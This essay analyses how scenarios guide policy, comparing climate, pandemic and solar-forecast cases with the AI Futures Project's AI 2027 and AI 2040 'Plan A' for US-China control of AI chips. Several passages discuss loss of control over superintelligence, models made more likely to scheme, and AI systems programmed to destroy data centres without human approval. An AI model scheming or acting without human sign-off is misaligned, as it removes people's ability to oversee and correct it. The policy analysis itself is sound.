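There is also good reason to keep studying very high warming, because both future emissions and the strength of the climate's response to them are uncertain. Hausfather and colleagues give a central estimate of 2.8°C of warming by 2100 for a pathway close to current policies, with a range of 2.1°C to 3.7°C. If governments roll those policies back, the central estimate is 3.3°C and the range reaches 4.4°C. It was sensible for an engineer to use RCP8.5 to check whether a sea wall would survive a very hot century. In *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026), the Dutch government research agency PBL still considers the country's existing climate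 scenarios a sound basis for adaptation.

RCP8.5 is no longer at the top of the scenario range. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who design scenarios for the next round of climate models, judged in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that emissions as high as those of its successor, SSP5-8.5, "have become implausible". RCP8.5 was unlikely from the start, and cheaper clean energy and new policies have since made it more so. President Trump, however, responded to the judgment by saying that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong.

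Treating RCP8.5 as a baseline exaggerated the danger, and would now also exaggerate the progress made since. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that the average scenario without climate policy led to about 3.5°C of warming, so policy and technology have lowered expected warming by around 0.7°C. Measured from RCP8.5, the reduction would appear to be 1.7°C.

Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities for the new pathways either, because researchers don't agree on how to estimate them. They do expect the highest and lowest pathways to be less likely than those in between. This useful warning is in the text of a technical paper, though, and readers missed a similar one about RCP8.5.

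### The influenza plan that met a coronavirus

British officials planned for pandemics using what they called reasonable worst-case scenarios. Before Covid-19 they had just two for infectious disease, an influenza pandemic and a much smaller outbreak of a new disease other than influenza. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, compares the number of deaths officials assumed in each.

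| Year of risk assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Neither scenario covered a pandemic of any disease other than influenza. The health department based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, although its expert committee had said it could not estimate how large such an outbreak might be.

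The government's only UK-wide pandemic strategy dated from 2011. The government said the strategy could be adapted to other diseases, but assumed that a new virus could not be contained once it was spreading. The aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. In the 2019 version of a smaller outbreak scenario, officials assumed that contact tracing would stop the outbreak, but they never prepared to do it on the scale of a pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned the strategy, and in March 2020 it imposed a lockdown for which it had no plan. A later report, summarised in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026), found that inadequate planning also helped delay protective equipment for health and care staff.

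Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that preparing for the wrong virus was a smaller mistake than planning to deal with a disaster instead of preventing it. He had an interest in blaming the strategy, which he had inherited and left unchanged for a year and a half, but the documents support him. The 2019 assessment stated that its influenza scenario left out the effect of any countermeasures, because officials couldn't predict how well they would work. The figure of 820,000 deaths was therefore a forecast of what would happen if the government did little, but planners treated it as fixed. Even if influenza had come, following the plan would have meant accepting deaths that the government might have prevented.

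Officials had a reasonable defence. Experts across the Western world agreed that influenza was the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett says it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, said that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. Hallett accepts that no government can foresee everything, but thinks the outbreaks of SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had made a larger coronavirus outbreak foreseeable.

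Hindsight makes it easier for an inquiry to call an event foreseeable, but one of this inquiry's main criticisms predates Covid-19. In 2010, a review of the response to swine flu noted concern that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. The risk assessors themselves wrote that readers should treat it as "a scenario, not a prediction". Officials still built nearly everything around it, and although they were right about the most likely threat, the plan was not good enough. Hallett wants future assessments to cover a wider range of scenarios and give less weight to likelihood.

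### Solar power and the scenarios that were "not forecasts"

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a World Energy Outlook every year. In the editions from 2002 to 2010, it projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar power in 2015. The world added 50 gigawatts, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from Greenpeace's journalism unit.

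In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Koomey describes how the error recurred. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay at about that level. Raising the starting point didn't correct the error, because the projection still left out growth. Suppose yearly installations start at 10 gigawatts and grow by 30% a year. After five years they reach about 37 gigawatts, nearly four times a flat projection. A forecaster who starts again the next year from 13 gigawatts, and again assumes no growth, will be wrong by the same factor. Expert panels made a related mistake with AI benchmarks.

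The IEA replied that its main scenario was an assessment of where the policies of the day would lead, not a forecast, and that governments kept adopting stronger policies. This is a legitimate kind of scenario, and critics should not judge it as if the IEA had predicted that policy would not change. The reply would be convincing if later policies explained most of the gap between the scenario and what happened.

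Unlike its scenarios, the IEA's short-range forecasts are meant as predictions, and it has had to raise those too. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) reported that the IEA's 2021 forecast of that year's growth in wind and solar was nearly 40% higher than the one it had made a year earlier. Part of the error arose because the IEA had expected Covid-19 to do more damage. But the largest revision was for China, where more projects than expected were going ahead without extra subsidies. That suggests the IEA had underestimated how cheap solar and wind power had become, as well as how much governments would support them.

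Commercial forecasters, who had no rule requiring them to hold policy constant, also underestimated solar installations. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected installations to peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts a year through 2024. The industry installed about 135 gigawatts in 2020, during the pandemic.

It is harder to show that any of this led to bad policy. Hans-Josef Fell, a former German member of parliament who leads the Energy Watch Group, said in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* that the IEA's projections had steered investment into fossil fuels and nuclear power. Fell was campaigning for renewable energy, but some governments and investors may well have relied on the projections. Others built ten times as much solar power as the IEA had projected, so many people clearly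 ignored them.

The same outlooks' projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, according to a study of every edition from 1993 to 2022 described by pv magazine. Total demand changes slowly, and solar power was still too small to affect it much. The IEA's good record on demand was a poor reason for a government to trust its solar figures, because solar was the fastest-changing part of the energy system.

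### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

These cases don't show what the same people would have decided without a scenario. Finding that out takes an experiment, and few researchers have run one. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on managers' judgement, all with students as subjects (*Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*, 2014). After using scenarios, business students in one experiment became less confident in their forecasts, while psychology students in another became more confident. In the third, scenarios made people less sensitive to how a problem was worded. A separate study of companies linked scenario planning to higher profits, but profitable companies may simply be more likely to do it.

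Phadnis and colleagues ran experiments in workshops at three American transport agencies that were considering roads, railways, ports and other projects for the next 30 years. The agencies chose experts from freight companies, government and elsewhere, and told them that their advice would feed into the agency's plans. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping the mix of professions similar across groups. Each group studied its scenario and judged the investments against it, and then the groups compared conclusions. The experts filled in the same questionnaire before the workshop, after working with one scenario, and after seeing them all.

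Participants changed either their recommendation or their confidence in it in 55% of cases by the end of the first workshop, and in nearly 70% by the end of the second. Average confidence at the second workshop barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%, so there was no sign of a drop in overconfidence, which scenarios are meant to reduce.

Experts who worked with one scenario tended to change their views of investments to fit it. At the second workshop, when experts changed their view of an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% of changes overall. For investments the group had found wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their views much less often. The scenarios were assigned at random, and nobody had told the groups that theirs was likely.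 However, the experts' own votes helped determine which investments counted as useful, so some of the effect may come from people staying consistent with what they had said an hour earlier.

At the third workshop, 27 experts chose among four ways to invest in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later.

| Strategy | Before the workshop | After seeing all the scenarios |
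|---|---|---|
| Option 1 (specific projects, least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Option 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Option 3 | 12% | 23% |
| Option 4 (funds only, most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

Seeing several futures seems to have moved the experts toward more flexible strategies, although half of their choices were still for the least flexible one. The result is less certain than the researchers' statistics imply, because they treated the 351 answers as independent when each expert gave 13 of them. The workshops also had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. Some answers would have changed anyway, since people rarely answer the same hard question identically twice. A day of discussion without scenarios might also have had a similar effect.

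The experiments also didn't test whether the new judgements were better. Finding out would take up to 30 years, and even then luck would affect which investments paid off. The experiments do show that scenarios can change experts' advice. This matters a good deal because laboratory studies have found that a vivid scenario can also distort people's sense of what is likely.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

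The closest precedent for AI 2027 is the misreading of RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario. Many readers took both as the expected future, though AI 2027 was a fast case by its authors' own account. But AI 2027 offered its scenario as a prediction, so the IEA's defense that its scenarios are not forecasts doesn't apply.

Policymakers also have much less time to notice a mistake in an AI scenario. Nine years passed between the publication of RCP8.5 and the comment in Nature, and another six before the scenario designers called such emissions implausible. Britain had not revised its influenza strategy for more than eight years when Covid-19 arrived. In AI 2027, less than three years pass between the opening and superintelligence. Van Vuuren and colleagues complain that running the last set of climate scenarios through all the models took from 2015 to 2020, so part of the projected period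 had already passed when the results came out. An AI scenario that went through a similar process could be obsolete before any official read it.

Because AI changes quickly, the early chapters of an AI scenario can be checked within months. But frequent feedback doesn't ensure that forecasts improve. The IEA could compare its solar projections with real installations every year, and it still kept projecting the same flat trend. Shell's planners could also look up oil reserves and work out how much each exporting government could spend. AI forecasters have no comparable data for the step from automated research to superintelligence.

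These cases don't give a reason to shift AI forecasts in a particular direction. RCP8.5 was too high when read as a forecast, the solar projections were far too low, and British officials correctly identified the most likely threat but faced a different one. The cases also can't show how often scenarios mislead policymakers, because people write about famous failures and rarely about plans that worked.

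People who write AI scenarios also have a stake in how others respond to them. Shell's planners worked for the company that would lose money if they were wrong, whereas the AI Futures Project both publishes forecasts and campaigns for a pause. A forecast of early danger helps that campaign, so the group could be too quick to accept evidence that points that way. The forecasts could also be the reason for the campaign, since anyone who sincerely expected superintelligence within a few years would probably campaign about it. It counts in the group's favour that it moved its dates later in 2025, even though this weakened its argument for urgency.

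A forecaster with no cause to promote isn't necessarily more accurate. The IEA was not campaigning for a pause or a treaty, yet by Unearthed's count it projected no growth in the yearly market for key renewable technologies in at least 15 consecutive outlooks.

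## What does a plan gain and lose by resting on one scenario?

AI 2040, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a single scenario that describes year by year what its authors think governments should do about superintelligence and what would follow. Writing the plan as a story helped the authors find gaps in it and has helped critics find more. But it also ties the plan to one set of dates and to an American government that makes unusually good choices.

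### What AI 2040 proposes

The AI Futures Project expects that if nobody intervenes, companies will race until they build superintelligence, which happens in 2030 in this scenario. It doesn't expect people to keep control of the superintelligence. Even if the companies managed to align their systems, a tiny group of people, or possibly one person, would command the world's only superintelligences for some months.

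In the scenario, the United States and China prevent this with an agreement in 2029. Scott Alexander, who contributed to AI 2040 but isn't a listed author, explains the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Most chips are already in data centres too big to hide, and the governments can trace many of the others through sales records. AI 2040 estimates that the search would find 98.5% of them.

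In the scenario, companies keep improving AI under inspection until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of top human experts (TED-AI) and use these systems to work on alignment. In 2040, once people are convinced that the AI is fully aligned, governments give it the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. This pace is slower than the default but still fast. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and governments have to cap economic growth at one doubling a year.

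Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Arms agreements tend to decay, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A government could also use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret project, which the authors think would need more than a decade to become dangerous. As chips and algorithms improve, people will eventually be able to train dangerous AI on hardware small enough to hide almost anywhere.

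The agreement also requires companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that this would improve safety research and let the public see what values a company was putting into its AI. It would also help companies in other countries catch up, which he wants because he fears that a few executives or one president could end up controlling all the most capable systems.

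The strangest term makes each country's computing power easy for the other to destroy. Tom Davidson explains in *Plan A's Problem with Dry Tinder* that nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. Each side's chips would need encrypted messages from the other government to keep running. A country that caught the other cheating would stop sending its messages and destroy the other's data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

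### The test behind the story

The AI Futures Project chose a story because of a test it calls scenario scrutiny. Under this test, anyone who proposes an AI policy should try to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals would fail, and it lists the faults that the attempt can expose.

Some proposals turn out to have little content. Supporters of "democratic, multinational" development of AGI, for example, may have no idea what it would involve. Others rely on a bad analogy. Retraining workers, as governments did after earlier waves of automation, may not help if AGI can also do the new jobs. "Beat China to AGI" doesn't specify what the winner would do while China caught up. People who propose a treaty may forget that its signatories will look for ways out. A policy can also fail to address the main problem. In AI 2027, a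 company has a possibly misaligned system and a Chinese rival two months behind, and making AI developers liable for damage would hardly affect what the company did next.

The test exposed an inconsistency in the authors' draft. They wanted the United States and China to pause before either had a superhuman coder, but then realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this changed their priorities for policy today. A list of principles could have included both an early pause and strict verification without showing that verification takes years to prepare.

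The liability example also shows a weakness of the test. Liability fails there because the story is about a race and a misaligned system. In a story about criminals misusing AI, the courts would still work and liability might do a lot of good. The AI Futures Project concedes this and says that arguing over which story is more plausible is part of the exercise. But someone who tests every policy against one favourite story will reject policies that would help in other futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* reduces this risk by varying whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

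Passing the test proves little, since a good writer can probably make a bad policy look plausible. A scenario has been compared to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid. The client should insist on seeing one, but having a blueprint isn't a reason to hire the firm.

### The odds the authors give it

The plan's authors don't expect governments to adopt it. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors put the chance at 3% to 15%. Rodriguez and Cox give a range of 5% to 20%, but for Plan A "or something like it". The two ranges are compatible, because the broader wording covers more possible futures and so should have a higher probability.

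Friedman also cites the project's estimate that the agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. This is probably one person's judgement, because in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion an author refers readers to the supplement on the deal's decline for "my probabilistic estimates". If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6.3% a year, or nearly one in five over three years. Multiplying the 52% chance of avoiding this outcome for ten years by the 3–15% chance of adoption gives a roughly 2% to 8% chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it in good order for a decade.

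Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out Plan A. That seems low given the 48% chance that the agreement fails. Even if every catastrophe followed a failed agreement, only about 31% of failures would end in catastrophe (15 ÷ 48), yet Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn on people. He may believe that a few years of safety work would still help after the agreement failed, or the 15% and 48% estimates may come from people who disagree.

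The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also now earlier than the timeline in its story. In July, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, which gave it about an even chance of happening before the 2029 agreement. By November, the group thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody slowed development. The group says it would like to see something like the plan soon, and that it chose dates because a concrete story needs them.

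But the plan depends on having enough time. Alexander thinks verification technology needs another one or two years of work. If a SAR arrives in 2027, the two governments might have to sign before they could properly check each other, or the United States might have to slow down alone first. The scenario doesn't show how to do either, because its agreement comes in 2029.

### Which parts are predictions?

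The AI Futures Project calls the adoption of Plan A a recommendation and its later effects predictions. Alexander instead says that America makes only good choices throughout the story, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when they have reason to. A wise American decision in 2035 is therefore a forecast by the project's account but a wish by Alexander's.

Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before publication, objects to this mixture in his critique "Selective Optimism", which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises and responds to in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Ngo calls AI 2040 an optimistic forecast and complains that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. His main example is the handover of power to AI in 2040, which he thinks is far too fast. Mowshowitz would also prefer a slower handover, and says the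 authors would too.

Readers can easily mistake the year in the title for a recommended deadline. Alexander says the scenario has superintelligence follow soon after the handover "just for narrative flow". He thinks that if the aligned AI said it needed until 2100 to be sure of a safe method, people should give it that long.

Ngo advised removing every date after the agreement. Mowshowitz replied that critics would have complained about the missing dates, and that some people will never read past a headline. That is true, but the AI Futures Project already knew from AI 2027 how people treat a year in a title. Thomas Larsen, the first listed author, has pointed to a supplement that separates the plan's aspirations from its predictions, which will help readers who open it. Readers can confuse the two in any prescriptive scenario, and clear labels in the story would prevent much of that confusion.

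Labels would not be enough if the plan's success depends on the unclear part. The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a joint ban. The reviewer objects that the countries keep making wise decisions even though their agreement has no procedure for settling such disputes. It is unclear whether this is a prediction or only a hope.

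One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to add, and argued that transparency and mutual vulnerability would be a big improvement on the present even if governments had to work out everything else as they went. That may be true, but countries that could cripple each other's economies would want to know how they would settle a dispute before either used that power. This gap is specific to Plan A, and the reviewer found it because Plan A included the scene.

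### The race and the takeoff

Ngo also doubts that the United States and China will race by default. He expects AI to cause so much political disruption at home that both governments become cautious, and he worries that talk of a race will help start one. Mowshowitz also dislikes the language of a race, but replies that people in Washington already think in those terms and would dismiss a story in which the two countries trusted each other. Another critic makes the opposite complaint, that AI 2040 doesn't take American hostility to China seriously enough.

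Kokotajlo and Larsen have moved some way toward Ngo. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) includes a "domestic-first" Plan A among the scenarios Larsen would like to see written. Under that version, an American government could begin without deciding whether China was determined to race.

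China might also not want the agreement. In the story, China signs partly because it is losing, but the reviewer puts the American lead at about eight months and isn't sure that the lead will grow or that Chinese leaders would see it as decisive. An author conceded that this would significantly weaken China's reason to sign, but added that it would strengthen America's, since the country that is falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal.

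Ngo's remaining objection is that AI 2040 accepts a sharp takeoff too readily, because AI's effects on the world have lagged well behind its test scores. METR's later findings at Anthropic weaken this objection somewhat, since faster AI research is itself an effect on the world. But AI could become very good at research without soon giving any country or company control over everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks slower economic change would leave the recommendations largely intact, but accepts that adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Vitalik Buterin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology and would be closer to AI 2040's position if he were confident of superintelligence in 2030, but he has no idea which is true.

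Uncertainty about the speed of takeoff is a reason not to base a plan on any single scenario. A scenario assumes one speed, which may not be the speed a government faces. Adding detail to AI 2040 wouldn't show what would be lost by following its plan if AI progressed slowly. That would take a separate scenario, and Larsen invites people to write versions that change any of the plan's assumptions.

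An implausible step in a scenario undermines only the steps that depend on it. The newsletter Faster, Please! suggests instead that one plainly absurd key premise is enough to discredit a whole scenario, just as a jury may disregard everything said by a witness who lied once. That comparison is misleading because a lie is evidence that the witness is dishonest about other things. People who reject superintelligence should reject most of Plan A, but those who only find data centres in Mongolia absurd can still support chip inspections.

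The amount of private computing is a good example of a detail in Plan A that could change. The reviewer complains that governments could read almost everything that passes through AI. The plan guarantees that companies keep no record of customers' queries on only 100,000 units of computing power, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, and allows 100 billion units without that protection, a ratio of about one to a million. An author replied that surveillance would be worse under every rival plan except a complete halt, but that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share.

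### Politics by assumption

Friedman argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. In AI 2040, an alarmed president quickly directs private laboratories, reorganises their data centres and commits the country to a decade-long agreement. But Congress controls legislation and spending, courts rule on property claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. Friedman thinks the plan assumes each country has the strengths of both.

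There may also be no terms that both sides would accept. China might be drawn to a deal that offered access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would probably refuse both. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Inspectors can discover whether a country has broken its promises, but as Friedman points out, inspections don't give a government a reason to keep those promises as technology and leaders change.

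Mowshowitz agrees that finding acceptable terms will be difficult at best, but notes that many peace agreements contained concessions that looked impossible until the parties signed. Covid-19 led governments to impose lockdowns and hand out trillions in cash, which few people would have predicted in January 2020. These examples are a good reason not to call Plan A impossible, but they don't make this particular agreement likely, because a frightened government could do many other things. For example, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post suggested that a president might take over the AI companies if voters disliked them enough, a possibility the story leaves out.

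The scenario's own test counts it as a fault when an actor ignores its incentives for no apparent reason, but the scenario openly makes an exception for the United States. It can still test whether inspections would catch Chinese cheating, but not whether an American government would adopt the plan or keep to it after the next election. Friedman is therefore right about the part of the plan that most needs testing.

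Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, crisis hotlines and concessions that either side could reverse, and would treat Plan A as a possible endpoint. Kokotajlo's own description of the plan is closer to this than to the single agreement in the story. He told Rodriguez to imagine hundreds of officials in constant contact, like American and Soviet staff during the Second World War. However, those countries had a common enemy, and their alliance ended soon after its defeat.

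One reader in the launch discussion criticised Plan A with a short scenario of their own. In it, an Indian company publishes a technique that makes its AI subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about fish near an ocean data centre. By the time its talks with India make progress, companies elsewhere have probably copied the technique, and because nothing terrible has happened, nobody starts a diplomatic fight. Later tests suggest that the technique may make models more likely to scheme. The regulator takes another month to ask the president to act, and he then has to show other leaders that he would go to war over an uncertain test result before they reach an agreement. The reader concluded that such oversight would slow progress by a factor of two at most, and that governments would do better to control chips and factories, which are physical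 objects. The reader also suggested dismantling the AI chip supply chain altogether, and a Plan A author replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better.

### If the agreement fails

Davidson is broadly sympathetic to the plan but worries that it would make a failure more dangerous, because the agreement holds back progress on algorithms while letting the world's computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson cites the plan's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Larsen's best guess is six times, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The table applies these figures to an explosion that would have taken a year without the extra computing power.

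| Speed-up for each tenfold increase | If the agreement fails in 2033 | If it fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

The shortest times are hard to believe. As a commenter on Davidson's post pointed out, some experiments take a week no matter how many chips a researcher has. Larsen's estimate is also for a tenfold cut in computing power, and may not hold for a ten-thousandfold increase. But even 30 days would leave governments very little time to react.

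Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat to destroy data centres, which is supposed to deter cheating. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. If America cheated, the same fear would stop China from destroying American data centres, because China would lose its own in return. To stop America from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

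Davidson suggests that AI systems could be programmed to bomb the data centres without human approval, which many people would find as frightening as the problem. The alternative is to freeze chip production and let algorithms improve slowly. Davidson leans toward starting that way, although it would give up some of the safety advantages of very large models whose reasoning people can read.

A different plan could avoid this danger, so the objection is mainly to Plan A. But it also shows a limit of any scenario that ends well. AI 2040 considers some ways the agreement could go wrong, such as aggressive Chinese cheating, but in its main path the agreement never breaks down, even though AI 2040 gives that outcome a substantial chance. Governments that signed such an agreement would need an equally detailed account of what would happen immediately after it failed.

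### Why write a plan that probably won't happen?

A plan that is unlikely to be adopted can still be worth writing, because the value of writing it depends on how much that raises the chance of adoption. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% without Plan A and 15% with it. If publishing the plan raises the chance of adoption by one percentage point, it lowers the overall risk by 0.35 percentage points, whether that chance goes from 3% to 4% or from 50% to 51%. That would be a large reduction for a year's work by a small team. The calculation probably overstates the plan's benefit, though, because a government wise enough to adopt it might otherwise have done something else sensible.

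Publishing a plan can also help even if it doesn't change how likely governments are to adopt it. If they make a deal in a crisis, they may have only weeks to draft it, and a detailed plan could save them from serious mistakes. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what comes next. Britain had no plan for a lockdown when it imposed one in March 2020, so preparation can matter even for a policy that seems unthinkable beforehand.

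The case is stronger still if part of the plan would be useful by itself. Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Greenblatt, another author, as saying that Plan A is unlikely to happen but reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality versions. That seems right for verification and transparency but doubtful for the rest, since a government that allowed the growth in computing power without a credible way to shut it down would face the danger Davidson describes without the plan's protection.

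Writing a plan that is unlikely to be adopted does harm if it draws people away from measures that governments might take sooner. Kokotajlo's advice to Rodriguez's listeners partly avoids this problem. He wants engineers to build devices that can verify what a data centre is doing, and policy staff to work on chip tracking, whistleblower protection and limits on the share of computing power that companies spend on research. None of this has to wait for a president who wants Plan A, and Friedman also thinks it is sensible to invest in verification research and stronger domestic regulators.

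## Are AI forecasts too unreliable to guide policy?

Rough forecasts are usually good enough for policies that cost little, because people who disagree widely about the danger can still agree on what to do. For expensive or coercive policies, such as halting AI research, the probability of harm matters a great deal, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to people making such estimates or to companies using them privately. They also accept forecasts of milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those. Their argument therefore applies much more to the ending of AI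 2027 than to its early chapters.

### Where a probability could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by citing past frequencies, offering a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Car insurers use the frequency of past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely superintelligence is or whether people would lose control of it.

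Theory can help forecast disasters that nobody has seen, such as large asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and no comparable model of either exists.

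Forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. Even after months of debate in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. For the superforecasters, the range was from close to zero to 1%. The critic titotal also argues that such estimates are very uncertain in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Extrapolating from deaths caused by today's AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but the worry is about systems that nobody has built yet.

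This part of the case is largely right, but it concerns the quality of the forecasts, not whether one-off events can have probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which defends such probabilities.

### Can a track record settle whom to trust?

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still point to a good track record. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus defends numerical forecasts partly because they let people see who has been right about AI.

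Narayanan and Kapoor reply with a thought experiment in which the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A perfect forecaster always gives the true probability. A cautious forecaster does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event whose real chance is one in a million. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the perfect forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

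So many questions are needed mainly because the two forecasters answer different ones, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle, but few forecasters have answered a thousand questions about very rare events. Skill at those questions might also not carry over to AI, just as an excellent record on elections would be little reason to trust a forecast that aliens will land next year.

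Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens, which may lead unsure forecasters to raise their estimates. They leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable way to decide who must make the case, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. Most panels have underestimated how capable AI would become.

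### What the critics would do instead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They add that the benefits and drawbacks of AI policies are as uncertain as the risks. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies, which they call nonproliferation, might help contain a superintelligence. But it would concentrate the market, and a single flaw in a widely used model could then expose every product built on it.

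They prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the harm they do. They divide the policies that support it into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building knowledge and skills, for example through research on AI risks, transparency rules and technical staff in government
- direct defences, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
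- spreading AI widely, through open models and competition among developers and regulators

They expect the first three groups to help whatever happens. The fourth would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing it cautiously for now. That recommendation depends on some judgment of how likely superintelligence is, even if it isn't stated as a number.

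In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs but not of safety. He thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that rivals can match the best models within months. They argue that if restrictions gain only a few months, governments should use that time to strengthen defences, for example by testing the security of hospitals and power grids or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that security researchers have long had free tools that find software flaws far faster than any unaided person, and that these tools have helped defenders a great deal.

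They also concede that the American government is bad at this kind of work, which needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. It had taken no concrete action even on transparency and audits, which both camps support. This is a serious weakness in a strategy that relies on competent government, although a treaty or a licensing system would rely on it too.

By November, the two had become more willing to plan for rapid progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think AI is much weaker on open-ended work than on tasks with checkable answers. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. They still think that human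 institutions will limit how fast society changes and that resilience "must become central".

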